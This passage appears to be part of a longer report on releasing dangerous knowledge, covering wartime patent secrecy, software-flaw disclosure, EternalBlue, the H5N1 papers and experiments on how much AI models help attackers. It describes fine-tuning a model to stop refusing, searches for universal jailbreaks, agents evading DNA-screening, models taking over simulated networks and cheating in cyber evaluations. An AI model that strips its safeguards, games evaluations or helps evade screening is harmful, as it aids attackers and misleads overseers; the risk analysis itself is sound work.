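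Contractors could ask permission to show a secret invention to suppliers and other trusted people. This may be why secrecy did not reduce citations to their patents. If so, it supports controlled access over complete secrecy. But contractors also had a government customer, which could have kept their fields active anyway.

Citations are an imperfect measure of follow-up work because the Patent Office began printing them only in February 1947, so earlier follow-up work is missing. Gross therefore also traced 561 new technical terms from the titles of non-contractors' patents, and found that terms from inventions kept secret for longer spread less. The gap in citations appears in patents filed three to four years after the original and then fades. Secrecy seems to have reduced follow-up work for a few years, but the secret inventions were not permanently forgotten.

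Secrecy also changed what firms worked on. Gross studied firms that had patented before the war and received at least one secrecy order during it. Between the early 1930s and 1946–50, a firm's chance of patenting in a field fell by about 27 percentage points more if the patent office had sealed all of its wartime applications in that field than if it had sealed almost none. The gap was still about 25 points in the late 1950s. For firms with fewer than 20 patents before the war, the gap was 67 points in 1946–50 and 40 by the late 1950s. Contractors showed no clear change.

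Some of these firms may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets instead of patents. Gross doubts that this explains much, because large firms would then have reacted most, but small firms did. Some evidence also suggests that secrecy kept products off the market. About a tenth of new chemical terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical company. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but the difference had disappeared by 1949.

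### Whether the secrets stayed out of print

To test whether the orders worked, Gross counted how often 1,143 word stems appeared each year in the text of non-secret patents and in books scanned by Google. The stems had all first appeared in patent titles during the war, nearly 100 of them in secret patents. Use of the secret terms grew no faster than use of the others until 1945, then jumped and stayed higher. Gross gives "radar", "fission" and "penicillin" as examples. Terms from patents that the agencies had reviewed but left open showed no such jump in the books.

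The orders therefore seem to have kept technical details out of print, although military classification of some of the same technology was partly responsible. It is much less clear that they kept anything from adversaries. Germany had developed its own radar before the war, and Soviet spies obtained unpublished information about the atomic bomb.

Secrecy thus did what the government wanted and also held back later invention, because a sealed patent was as unavailable to a small radio manufacturer in Ohio as it was to a German engineer. In terms of the test for access, Gross measured some of the benefit that honest users lost but could not measure the harm that secrecy prevented. Losing a few years of follow-up work was a small loss if the orders kept an important weapon from Germany, but it gained the country nothing if Germany already had an equivalent.

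The total harm to American invention is also uncertain. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, which suggests the harm was limited, but Gross had no good comparison group for whole fields. A longer programme might have done more harm.

### Attacks before and after a flaw becomes public

A *zero-day attack* exploits a software flaw that is not yet public. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, looked for such attacks in records from 11 million computers running Symantec antivirus products. They took files that Symantec had since recognised as malicious and searched old download records to see whether the files had been circulating before the flaws they exploited became public.

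A study of 11 million computers found 18 software flaws that attackers had exploited before the flaws were publicly disclosed, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to such "zero-day" attacks. The attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure, and in 15 of the 18 cases they reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between two and 100,000.

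One likely reason for the increase is that attackers have a reason to choose their targets carefully while a flaw is secret. Every attack risks alerting the software's maker, who can then repair the flaw for everyone. Once the flaw is public, attackers have no secret to protect, and many more people can exploit it.

The size of the increase is uncertain because Bilge and Dumitras measured different things before and after disclosure. The earlier figures count downloads of malicious files, while the later ones count detections by antivirus software. A detected attack has often failed, so a thousandfold rise in attacks does not mean that damage rose as much. The study had no comparison group of similar flaws that stayed secret, and some of the attacks might have spread anyway. Its method also missed 24 zero-day flaws that Symantec's analysts had reported, partly because it could not trace attacks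 hidden in ordinary documents.

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) compared attacks on software flaws that were secret, public without a patch, or patched. They counted attacks on 328 randomly chosen flaws using 14 *honeypots*, computers with no legitimate users, so almost all incoming traffic is an attack. The counts covered nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. Only 44 of the flaws were attacked.

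Published flaws drew about 0.74 more attacks per computer per day than flaws that stayed secret, and patching a public flaw reduced attacks by about 0.48. In a second analysis, which adjusted for lasting differences between flaws and for where the honeypots were, publication added only 0.11 attacks a day and patching added 0.17. In a third, which also adjusted for elapsed time, patching a public flaw reduced attacks by about 31 a day. That figure is hard to believe, since the honeypots recorded an average of less than one attack a day on each flaw. Publication appears to increase attacks in all three analyses, but the effect of patching remains unclear.

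Attackers may learn about flaws from their patches. When a flaw became public together with a patch, the first attack came after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days when it became public without one.

Honeypots mainly attract indiscriminate attacks, and they record attempts rather than losses. The data also come from a time when fewer programs updated automatically, so users today may be better protected by the time an attack arrives.

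How people disclose a flaw may affect the timing of attacks more than their number. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. After full disclosure, attacks began sooner, spread faster and reached more of the potential targets, but the total number of attacks was about the same. Bilge and Dumitras compared attacks on the same flaw before and after it became public, so their findings do not contradict these.

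Full disclosure also had a larger effect when people were reporting many flaws at once. Knowledge of a flaw is nonrival, but staff time spent dealing with one flaw can't be spent on another. An organisation that could handle ten warnings in a month may not manage a thousand, even if every warning comes with a free patch. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports on an analysis in which attackers exploited flaws faster than defenders patched them for about nine of the 15 months studied.

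### Whether disclosure speeds up patches

The main argument for disclosing software flaws is that it pushes software makers to fix them, and the theory of disclosure delay also relies on this. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested it in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, using records from the security website SecurityFocus and from CERT, an American centre that coordinates responses to software flaws. They found that disclosure made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to appear at any given moment. A company with a 4% chance of releasing a patch in a given week would have had about a 10% chance after disclosure. Companies also responded faster to severe flaws and to flaws that CERT had disclosed.

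The blog The Shape of Code (2016) plotted the study's data from 2001 to 2003 and questioned the popular belief that publicity makes companies patch flaws faster. The raw times could be misleading, though. If people tend to report the worst flaws privately, and companies patch the worst flaws first, private reports will get faster patches even if publicity helps. The statistical estimate is probably a better guide than the raw times, but researchers can adjust only for differences that somebody recorded.

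Disclosure therefore seems to lead to both more attacks and earlier patches. Which effect matters more depends partly on how quickly people install the patches, as became clear in 2017.

### EternalBlue

The US National Security Agency (NSA) used EternalBlue, a hacking tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows, for more than five years, according to former officials who spoke to the *Washington Post*. The agency did not tell Microsoft about the flaw, because a patch would have made the tool much less useful.

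In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that appeared to come from the NSA. The agency reportedly warned Microsoft about a Windows flaw, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. Five days earlier, *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017) had reported RAND Corporation research on whether agencies like the NSA should disclose such flaws or keep them secret. The question had been hard to answer because little was known about how often other people find the same flaws.

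On 14 April the Shadow Brokers put EternalBlue online, where anyone could download it.

On 12 May a program called WannaCry used the tool to spread, locking people's files and demanding payment. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries before a British security researcher found a way to stop most of its spread. It disrupted at least a third of the National Health Service's trusts in England, which cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. Estimates of the worldwide damage range from about $4 billion to $8 billion, although the attackers collected only around $140,000 in ransom. The US government later blamed North Korea.

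On 27 June another program, NotPetya, spread from Ukraine to companies in many other countries. It also demanded payment, but in fact it destroyed data. The shipping company Maersk estimated its losses at up to $300 million, and the White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military.

American spies, North Korean extortionists and Russian saboteurs all used the same tool, and the North Koreans and Russians did not have to discover the flaw it exploited themselves.

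Microsoft gave the patch to all users of its supported systems, but each organisation had to install it. WannaCry arrived 59 days after the patch. If installation took 63 days on average, the figure that Landolt and colleagues use for the software sector, and every unpatched computer was equally likely to be patched on any given day, 39% of computers would still have been vulnerable. By the time of NotPetya, 105 days after the patch, the share would have been 19%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why many computers can remain vulnerable after a patch is released. The health service had warned its hospitals in March and April to install this patch. Some organisations also used old versions of Windows, for which Microsoft released a free patch only after WannaCry struck.

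Some of the damage would have happened without the leak of EternalBlue, because NotPetya had other ways of spreading, including some that worked on patched computers. The damage figures are rough estimates, not sums of audited losses. Nobody outside the government can say what the NSA learned by using the tool. If the agency had told Microsoft about the flaw years earlier, most computers would probably have been safe by 2017, but it would have lost whatever intelligence the tool provided in the meantime.

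### The bird flu papers

The argument over whether to publish two papers on H5N1 bird flu took place largely in the open, unlike the decision to release EternalBlue, on which nobody consulted the public or outside experts. In August 2011 a group led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and another led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin submitted studies to *Science* and *Nature*. Both had found that the virus could become transmissible through the air between mammals. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections.

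The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review the papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions and leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The government planned to control access to those details by sharing them privately with scientists and health officials who needed them. In January 2012 leading flu researchers also agreed to pause similar experiments for 60 days, but the pause eventually lasted about a year.

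In February, flu experts and officials at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication after a delay. The American board reconsidered at the end of March. It voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper, and 12 to 6 to support publication of Fouchier's after some further clarifications.

The board changed its view partly because the papers had been revised. The new versions explained the results and their limits more clearly, and a majority concluded that the information would not immediately enable anyone to cause harm. Members had also heard new evidence that the details could help health agencies recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Officials had planned to share the details privately, but they could not find a quick, practical way to reach everyone who needed them and nobody else, partly because of export laws. Countries that supply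 virus samples might also have stopped cooperating if they could not see the results.

One member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained that the meeting had been set up to favour publication. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending the revised paper to *Science*, and granted it in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Both papers included their methods.

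Because private sharing failed, the board had to choose between publishing everything and keeping the details even from people who could use them to protect the public. A working system for sharing the details might have led to a different vote. Such a system would have needed both research groups, both journals and more than one government to cooperate, because any one holder of the details could have made them public. This is the situation behind the unilateralist's curse. Even with that cooperation, the system could not have kept the basic finding secret, because Fouchier had described it at a conference in September 2011.

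### Disasters that leave no data

These cases provide different evidence about what happens when many people can use the same disclosure. Gross's comparison of long and short secrecy is the best evidence of what honest users lose when a large body of knowledge is withheld, but it relies on patent citations, which do not record use by enemies. Bilge and Dumitras's comparison of the same flaws before and after disclosure can show how far an attack spreads once others can copy it, but not how much of that spread disclosure caused. The honeypot study comes closer to measuring disclosure's effect because it compared flaws at different stages during the same weeks. However, its averages provide little information about the rare flaw that matters most.

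EternalBlue shows that several hostile groups can use one leaked tool at the same time. We can't use this case to estimate how often that happens, because we know about the tool only through the leak. Intelligence agencies may hold many tools that have never leaked, and outsiders cannot count them.

There is no public evidence that anyone has used the bird flu papers to attack people in the 14 years since they appeared, but, as with the forecasts of epidemics, so short a period is weak evidence of safety. If the papers created a 0.2% yearly risk of a pandemic that did $10 trillion of damage, that pandemic would probably not have happened yet, but the expected cost would be $20 billion a year.

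It is just as hard to see when secrecy has worked. If the board had kept the details out of print and thereby prevented an epidemic, nobody would have known. The historical record is therefore most useful for judging frequent, moderate harms such as computer crime, and least useful for judging the rare catastrophes that are the strongest reason for secrecy.

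## Experiments on how much AI models help would-be attackers

Researchers can measure one quantity in the test for open release, the uplift d, without waiting for an attack. If someone would succeed with probability p₀ without an AI model and p₁ with one, then

d = p₁ − p₀.

Three kinds of experiment provide evidence about d. A *randomised trial* randomly gives some people a model and compares them with people who have only the internet. It estimates both p₀ and p₁, but it is slow and expensive. Testing the model alone is quicker but leaves out the mistakes that users make. In a *worst-case test*, a developer retrains its own model to be as dangerous as possible before deciding whether to publish the weights, because anyone who downloads them could do the same. The experiments mostly use harmless substitutes for the real task, such as a practice network or a virus that does not cause disease.

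### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a physical laboratory, whose results forecasters had greatly overestimated. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet but no AI tools.

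For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week. Their tasks represented the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they made is a type that doctors use in gene therapy. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

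Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The measured uplift is therefore −1.4 percentage points, but with only nine successes, the true difference could plausibly be anything from about ten points worse to seven points better with models. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

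No single task showed a statistically significant difference either, although the group with models did better on four of the five. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. People with models also finished that task about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models reached the step.

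Hong and colleagues then pooled the five tasks in an unplanned analysis. They estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, they estimated a factor of 1.3, which would raise the internet group's 6.6% success rate by about two percentage points.

The models often suggested wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. The groups with and without the models both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like better than text does. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. By the eighth week, users had become less convinced that the models were helping, while the group without them increasingly believed they were missing out.

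The trial is good evidence against a very large uplift for unaided beginners in mid-2025, but it cannot reliably detect the small uplifts that matter most for release decisions. The earlier examples assumed an uplift of one percentage point for sabotage of a power grid and a tenth of a point for a pandemic. To reliably detect a one-point rise, from 6.6% to 7.6%, a trial would need about 10,000 people in each group.

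Real attackers would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join the steps together, which the participants did not have to do. But attackers might have more time or training, and models have improved a great deal since the experiments. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

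### Novices at a computer

Models helped much more when the whole task took place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% with only the internet to just over 17% with several leading models.

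In the paper, novices with models were about three and a half times as accurate as those without. The headline figure of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio. Average scores varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 5% | 28% |
| Knowledge of human pathogens | 10% | 41% |
| Designing DNA fragments | 17% | 78% |
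| Long virology design problem | 58% | 53% |

The models gave no measurable benefit on the long virology problem. Everyone had received the key scientific paper for it, so the models had less to find. The organisers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models refused some requests.

On virology troubleshooting and human pathogens, novices with models outscored experts who had only the internet. The experts scored 22% and 31%, but had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Both results rest on just ten novices, who alternated between working with and without models for two months. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and did the longer problems, were randomly assigned.

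Many novices would have done better to copy the model's answer. On a molecular biology test, models working alone scored 49%, while novices with models scored 25%. Safeguards were not much of an obstacle, since about 90% of the people with models showed no sign of trouble with them.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares this study with the laboratory trial and concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. The studies also differed in their participants and scoring, so the type of work may not explain the whole gap. But the pattern fits the earlier example, in which even perfect help with planning could not make up for a difficult laboratory step.

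Most earlier trials were so small that they could detect only a very large effect. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two trials from 2024 that found no significant uplift and two laboratory pilots from 2025, with eight and ten participants, that were also inconclusive. In a 2025 trial by Anthropic, people did 2.5 times as well with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.7 times as well with the smaller Sonnet 4.

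Before releasing its open model Beam, the company Reflection tried to measure how much risk the model would add beyond that of the open models attackers already had. Comparisons with the internet do not measure this. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), ten novices with Beam and ten with Kimi K3 wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus, and Reflection scored the plans on 14 points. The difference between the two groups' scores was not statistically significant, and nobody tested whether any of the plans would work. With groups this small, a developer could easily miss a moderate increase in risk.

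### Models that work alone

If a model can complete a whole task by itself, its user can hand the task over. When the model's own success rate is m, the user's success rate with the model, p₁, is at least m. The uplift is then at least m − p₀ under the conditions of the test, where p₀ is the user's success rate without the model. For a beginner who would otherwise fail, this minimum is nearly m. An expert team that would have succeeded anyway gains little except time.

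*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on writing code for laboratory robots, designing DNA fragments and evading DNA suppliers' screening. Every agent beat the median expert on all three tasks. In follow-up experiments, a robot running one model's code assembled DNA correctly.

A robot could therefore do some of the manual work that so many novices failed at in the laboratory trial, although somebody would still have to buy it, load it and notice when something went wrong. The screening result is a reason to be cautious about the forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics, because experts expected DNA screening, together with other measures, to remove most of the added risk.

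Tests of the model alone can understate or overstate its abilities. The UK AI Security Institute found that raising the limit on computing power changed how capable models appeared and which tasks they could solve, so a tight limit can hide a dangerous ability. It also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which can make a model look more skilled than it is.

### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

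Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least $1 million of computing power, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

Researchers first rewarded a model for complying with dangerous requests, which cut refusals to almost zero without making the model less capable. They then gave one version access to a web browser and trained it on biology problems, and trained another on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

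The biology version improved substantially on many tests, partly because it had stopped refusing. It still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On OpenAI's biology tests, it beat the company's closed o3 model by one point on one test and scored lower on the rest. On four tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points more than DeepSeek's R1, an open model that was already available.

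The hacking version hardly improved. Neither it nor o3 could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability already available from open models, but would not substantially advance it. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that OpenAI's safety advisers judged the retrained model to be below the company's "High" level in both fields. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

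The comparison probably overstates how far gpt-oss was ahead of its open rivals, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rivals. But they may have underestimated what an attacker could do with gpt-oss, since their training sets were small and their supporting software was simple. OpenAI was judging its own product, and no novices took part. A lead of a few points on a biology test cannot be used as d in the formula for release, because nobody knows how many more people could complete an attack as a result.

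The study also cast doubt on limiting training data as a safeguard. OpenAI had cut some biology data by about half in the model's original training, but this had no clear effect on its scores. In October 2026, AISI found that leaving out data did work for open protein models, though retraining might undo the protection.

### Breaking into a simulated company

Sixteen months after the gpt-oss study, OpenAI's best models could break into a much harder network. AISI tests this ability on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model tries to take over. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an AISI range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. AISI reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts.

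AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. It represents a company that does sensitive research and follows many good security practices. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no deliberately planted way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems without instructions on how to do it. AISI announced the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

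| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier cyber ranges.

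Twelve successes in 12 runs suggest a true success rate of at least 73% under the same conditions. For a beginner with no chance of breaking in alone, that would be an uplift of more than 70 percentage points.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes conditions that favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Automated security software protected the network, but no person or AI was there to respond to an intrusion. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. One standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users.

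The test had no defenders, which is probably its most important difference from a well-run company, where a security team would have time to notice an attack that lasts 15 hours. Many small organisations have no such team, so the test may be more realistic for them. AISI also noted that a human guide, better supporting software or a larger budget could make the models more successful. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

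Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more mixed results from a separate test on real software and hardware. The success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult group.

### What a $168 attack says about scarcity

Ord suggested that the cost of running a model could protect against misuse even after its weights had spread. For this kind of attack, $168 is too little to keep many people out. If the model succeeded against a real, defended company only 1% of the time, a successful attack would cost an average of $16,800 in computing. The extortionist in the earlier example hoped to collect $10 million. Counting only the cost of computing, an attempt would be worthwhile for him if the chance of collecting that sum were better than about one in 60,000.

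OpenAI can spread the cost of its chips over many customers, but someone with a stolen or downloaded copy of a similar model might have to rent whole machines. If the model needed 64 chips, the minimum that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3, and each rented for $3 an hour, a 15.4-hour attack would cost about $3,000. That is much more than $168, but a small criminal group could still afford it.

The cost of computing power limits how many attacks someone can carry out. At the median cost in AISI's test, attacking 10,000 companies once each would take about $1.7 million. Most amateurs could not pay that, but a state or a large criminal organisation could. The median cost fell by about 60% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so this limit is weakening.

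The main protection is OpenAI's control of the weights and the safeguards. If the weights leaked, the cost of computing would do little to stop a single determined attacker. Ord's argument is stronger for tasks that need thousands of times as much computation.

### From test results to real attacks

Tests are better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. Zhang, who proposed the six-part description of attackers, quotes the computer scientist David Krueger making this point to Canada's House of Commons in February 2026. That month, Anthropic said that even extensive testing could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a state with moderate resources develop weapons of mass destruction. Likewise, a novice's failure in a laboratory is weak evidence of what a trained team could do with the same model.

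None of these experiments measures the malicious share. The volunteers were trying to finish a task, not to hurt anyone, and attacks on a simulated network don't measure how many people would attack a real one. The larger the uplift, the more important it is to know that share. In the earlier extortion example, raising the uplift from one point to 70 would lower the break-even malicious share from one in 101 to one in 7,001.

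Some evidence suggests that these skills carry over to real systems. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and other credentials. But *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports no large rise in cyberattacks by September. The tests may exaggerate the danger, attackers may not yet have had access to the best models, or victims may not have noticed the intrusions.

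The tests also don't measure how much AI helps defenders. For a few hundred dollars, a hospital with access to the model could have it attack a copy of the hospital's network to find security holes. The hospital would then have to fix them without disrupting patient care. Martin reports that software makers issued patches at a record rate over the summer, which suggests that AI was already helping some defenders. But Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers could. A fairer test would give both sides the same model, allow defenders realistic time for repairs, and count how many attacks still succeeded.

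## How long a dangerous AI capability stays exclusive

GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's simulated company in every run, but anyone who wants to use it against a real company has to get access from OpenAI, which can refuse. The capability is nonrival but not yet a public bad, because one company can still keep it from attackers. This exclusivity lasts only until attackers can get a comparable capability elsewhere. The best-documented example of how long that takes is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026.

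### From 50 organisations to the public

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered them up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic expected less careful developers to have similar capabilities before long, so the restricted release in effect gave defenders a head start with no fixed end.

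By 2 June the Project Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to join. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within six to 12 months. It also said that, to Anthropic's knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to release such models publicly.

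One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, saying its safeguards were now strong enough. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but in Fable 5 separate AI systems watch for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It released Mythos 5, which lacks the hacking safeguards, only to the Glasswing partners. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden uses, and found none, although AISI made some progress towards one.

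The public therefore got most of the model's abilities nine weeks after Project Glasswing began, while the hacking ability stayed exclusive as long as the safeguards held. Three days after the launch, the US government decided that the safeguards might not hold and ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it cut off everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, which publishes its models' weights. The government lifted the order on 30 June, as the Commerce Secretary confirmed (Fortune, 2026).

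In this episode, controlled access let a government withdraw a model from its users on the day it gave the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* puts the number of those users in the hundreds of millions. The main limit of controlled access is that the government could not do the same with copies of a downloaded model that could find the same flaws.

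In October Anthropic widened access again, opening three tiers to security professionals who apply and qualify. More recipients mean more chances of a leak. If each organisation had a 0.1% chance per year of letting an outsider use its account, the chance of at least one such leak would be about 5% with 50 organisations and 18% with 200. But Anthropic can close a misused account, because the organisations can use the model but don't have its weights.

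### How large the lead was

Exclusive access matters less if older models can do nearly the same thing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated Mythos Preview's lead by combining about 15 security tests into one index. Most of them measure how well a model can exploit a flaw once someone has found it. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which appeared at about the same time, was about three months ahead.

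Some sceptics said the two models were equally good. Epoch AI explains that some of the comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

The lead in *finding* flaws is less clear. Among 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the free credits also paid for much more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security startup AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. In curl, heavily audited software that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

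AISLE's result suggests that the Glasswing partners had a larger advantage over attackers in building working attacks than in finding flaws. It does not show that small models could have replaced Mythos Preview, because recognising a flaw is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code.

### How far open models are behind

The best open model is about six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, according to the most recent estimate, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (16 October 2026). The estimate uses the same kind of index, on which the best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

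AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had measured the delay in July with its own tests. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks, then matched each open-weight model to the closed model with the most similar results and compared their release dates. It also ran each model ten times on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

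| Measurement | Open model | Closed equivalent | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, security index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Best closed models at the time | 6–7 months |

AISI had found a delay of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed by the summer of 2026. Epoch AI used different tests, so its October figure does not show that the gap has widened again. For general AI ability, Epoch AI estimated an average delay of four months since January 2026.

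AISI may have slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them. They were also cheaper to run, with a long attempt on the simulated network costing about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $85 for either Claude model. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, but judged it significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

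Nobody can measure how long a closed model's lead lasts until an open model catches up, so the longest leads are recorded last. *How far behind are open models?* gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, which matched the result of OpenAI's o1-preview on one test 4.3 months later. It is unclear whether that gap should be dated to the first model or the second. The post also warns that the first model to pass a threshold may have done so by luck. Closed models tend to take more tests, so such luck makes their lead look longer.

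The choice of method shifts the forecast for Mythos Preview by about seven months. If open models match every closed model after six or seven months, one would match Mythos Preview in October or November 2026. But Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend. If open models improve steadily, without a similar jump, they would need about seven more months and would match it in May or June 2027. AISI similarly notes that its own figure does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps it saw in April.

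### A match on one test

The open model GLM-5.3 overtook Mythos Preview on a prominent test, CyberGym, in less than five months. In CyberGym, a model receives descriptions of 1,507 known software flaws and has to use each one to crash a program. DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* reports a score of 83.1% for Mythos Preview in April. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports 84.5% for GLM-5.3 in August.

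The 1.4-point gap on CyberGym is weak evidence that the models are equally capable. Epoch AI considers the test nearly exhausted, partly because about 5% of its descriptions are too vague to use, so good models bunch together near the top. Another test, ExploitBench, measures whether models can turn flaws in a web browser's code into working attacks. According to Axios, GLM-5.3 came third when Z.ai ran it there, behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5.

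An attacker needs only a model that is good enough for the job, not the best one. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. Each attack required only one click from the victim. The model worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Anthropic had found that Mythos Preview could build attacks from eight of 18 recent Firefox fixes. The two exercises differed, so they do not show that the models are equally good, but this skill is no longer exclusive.

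### How exclusivity ends

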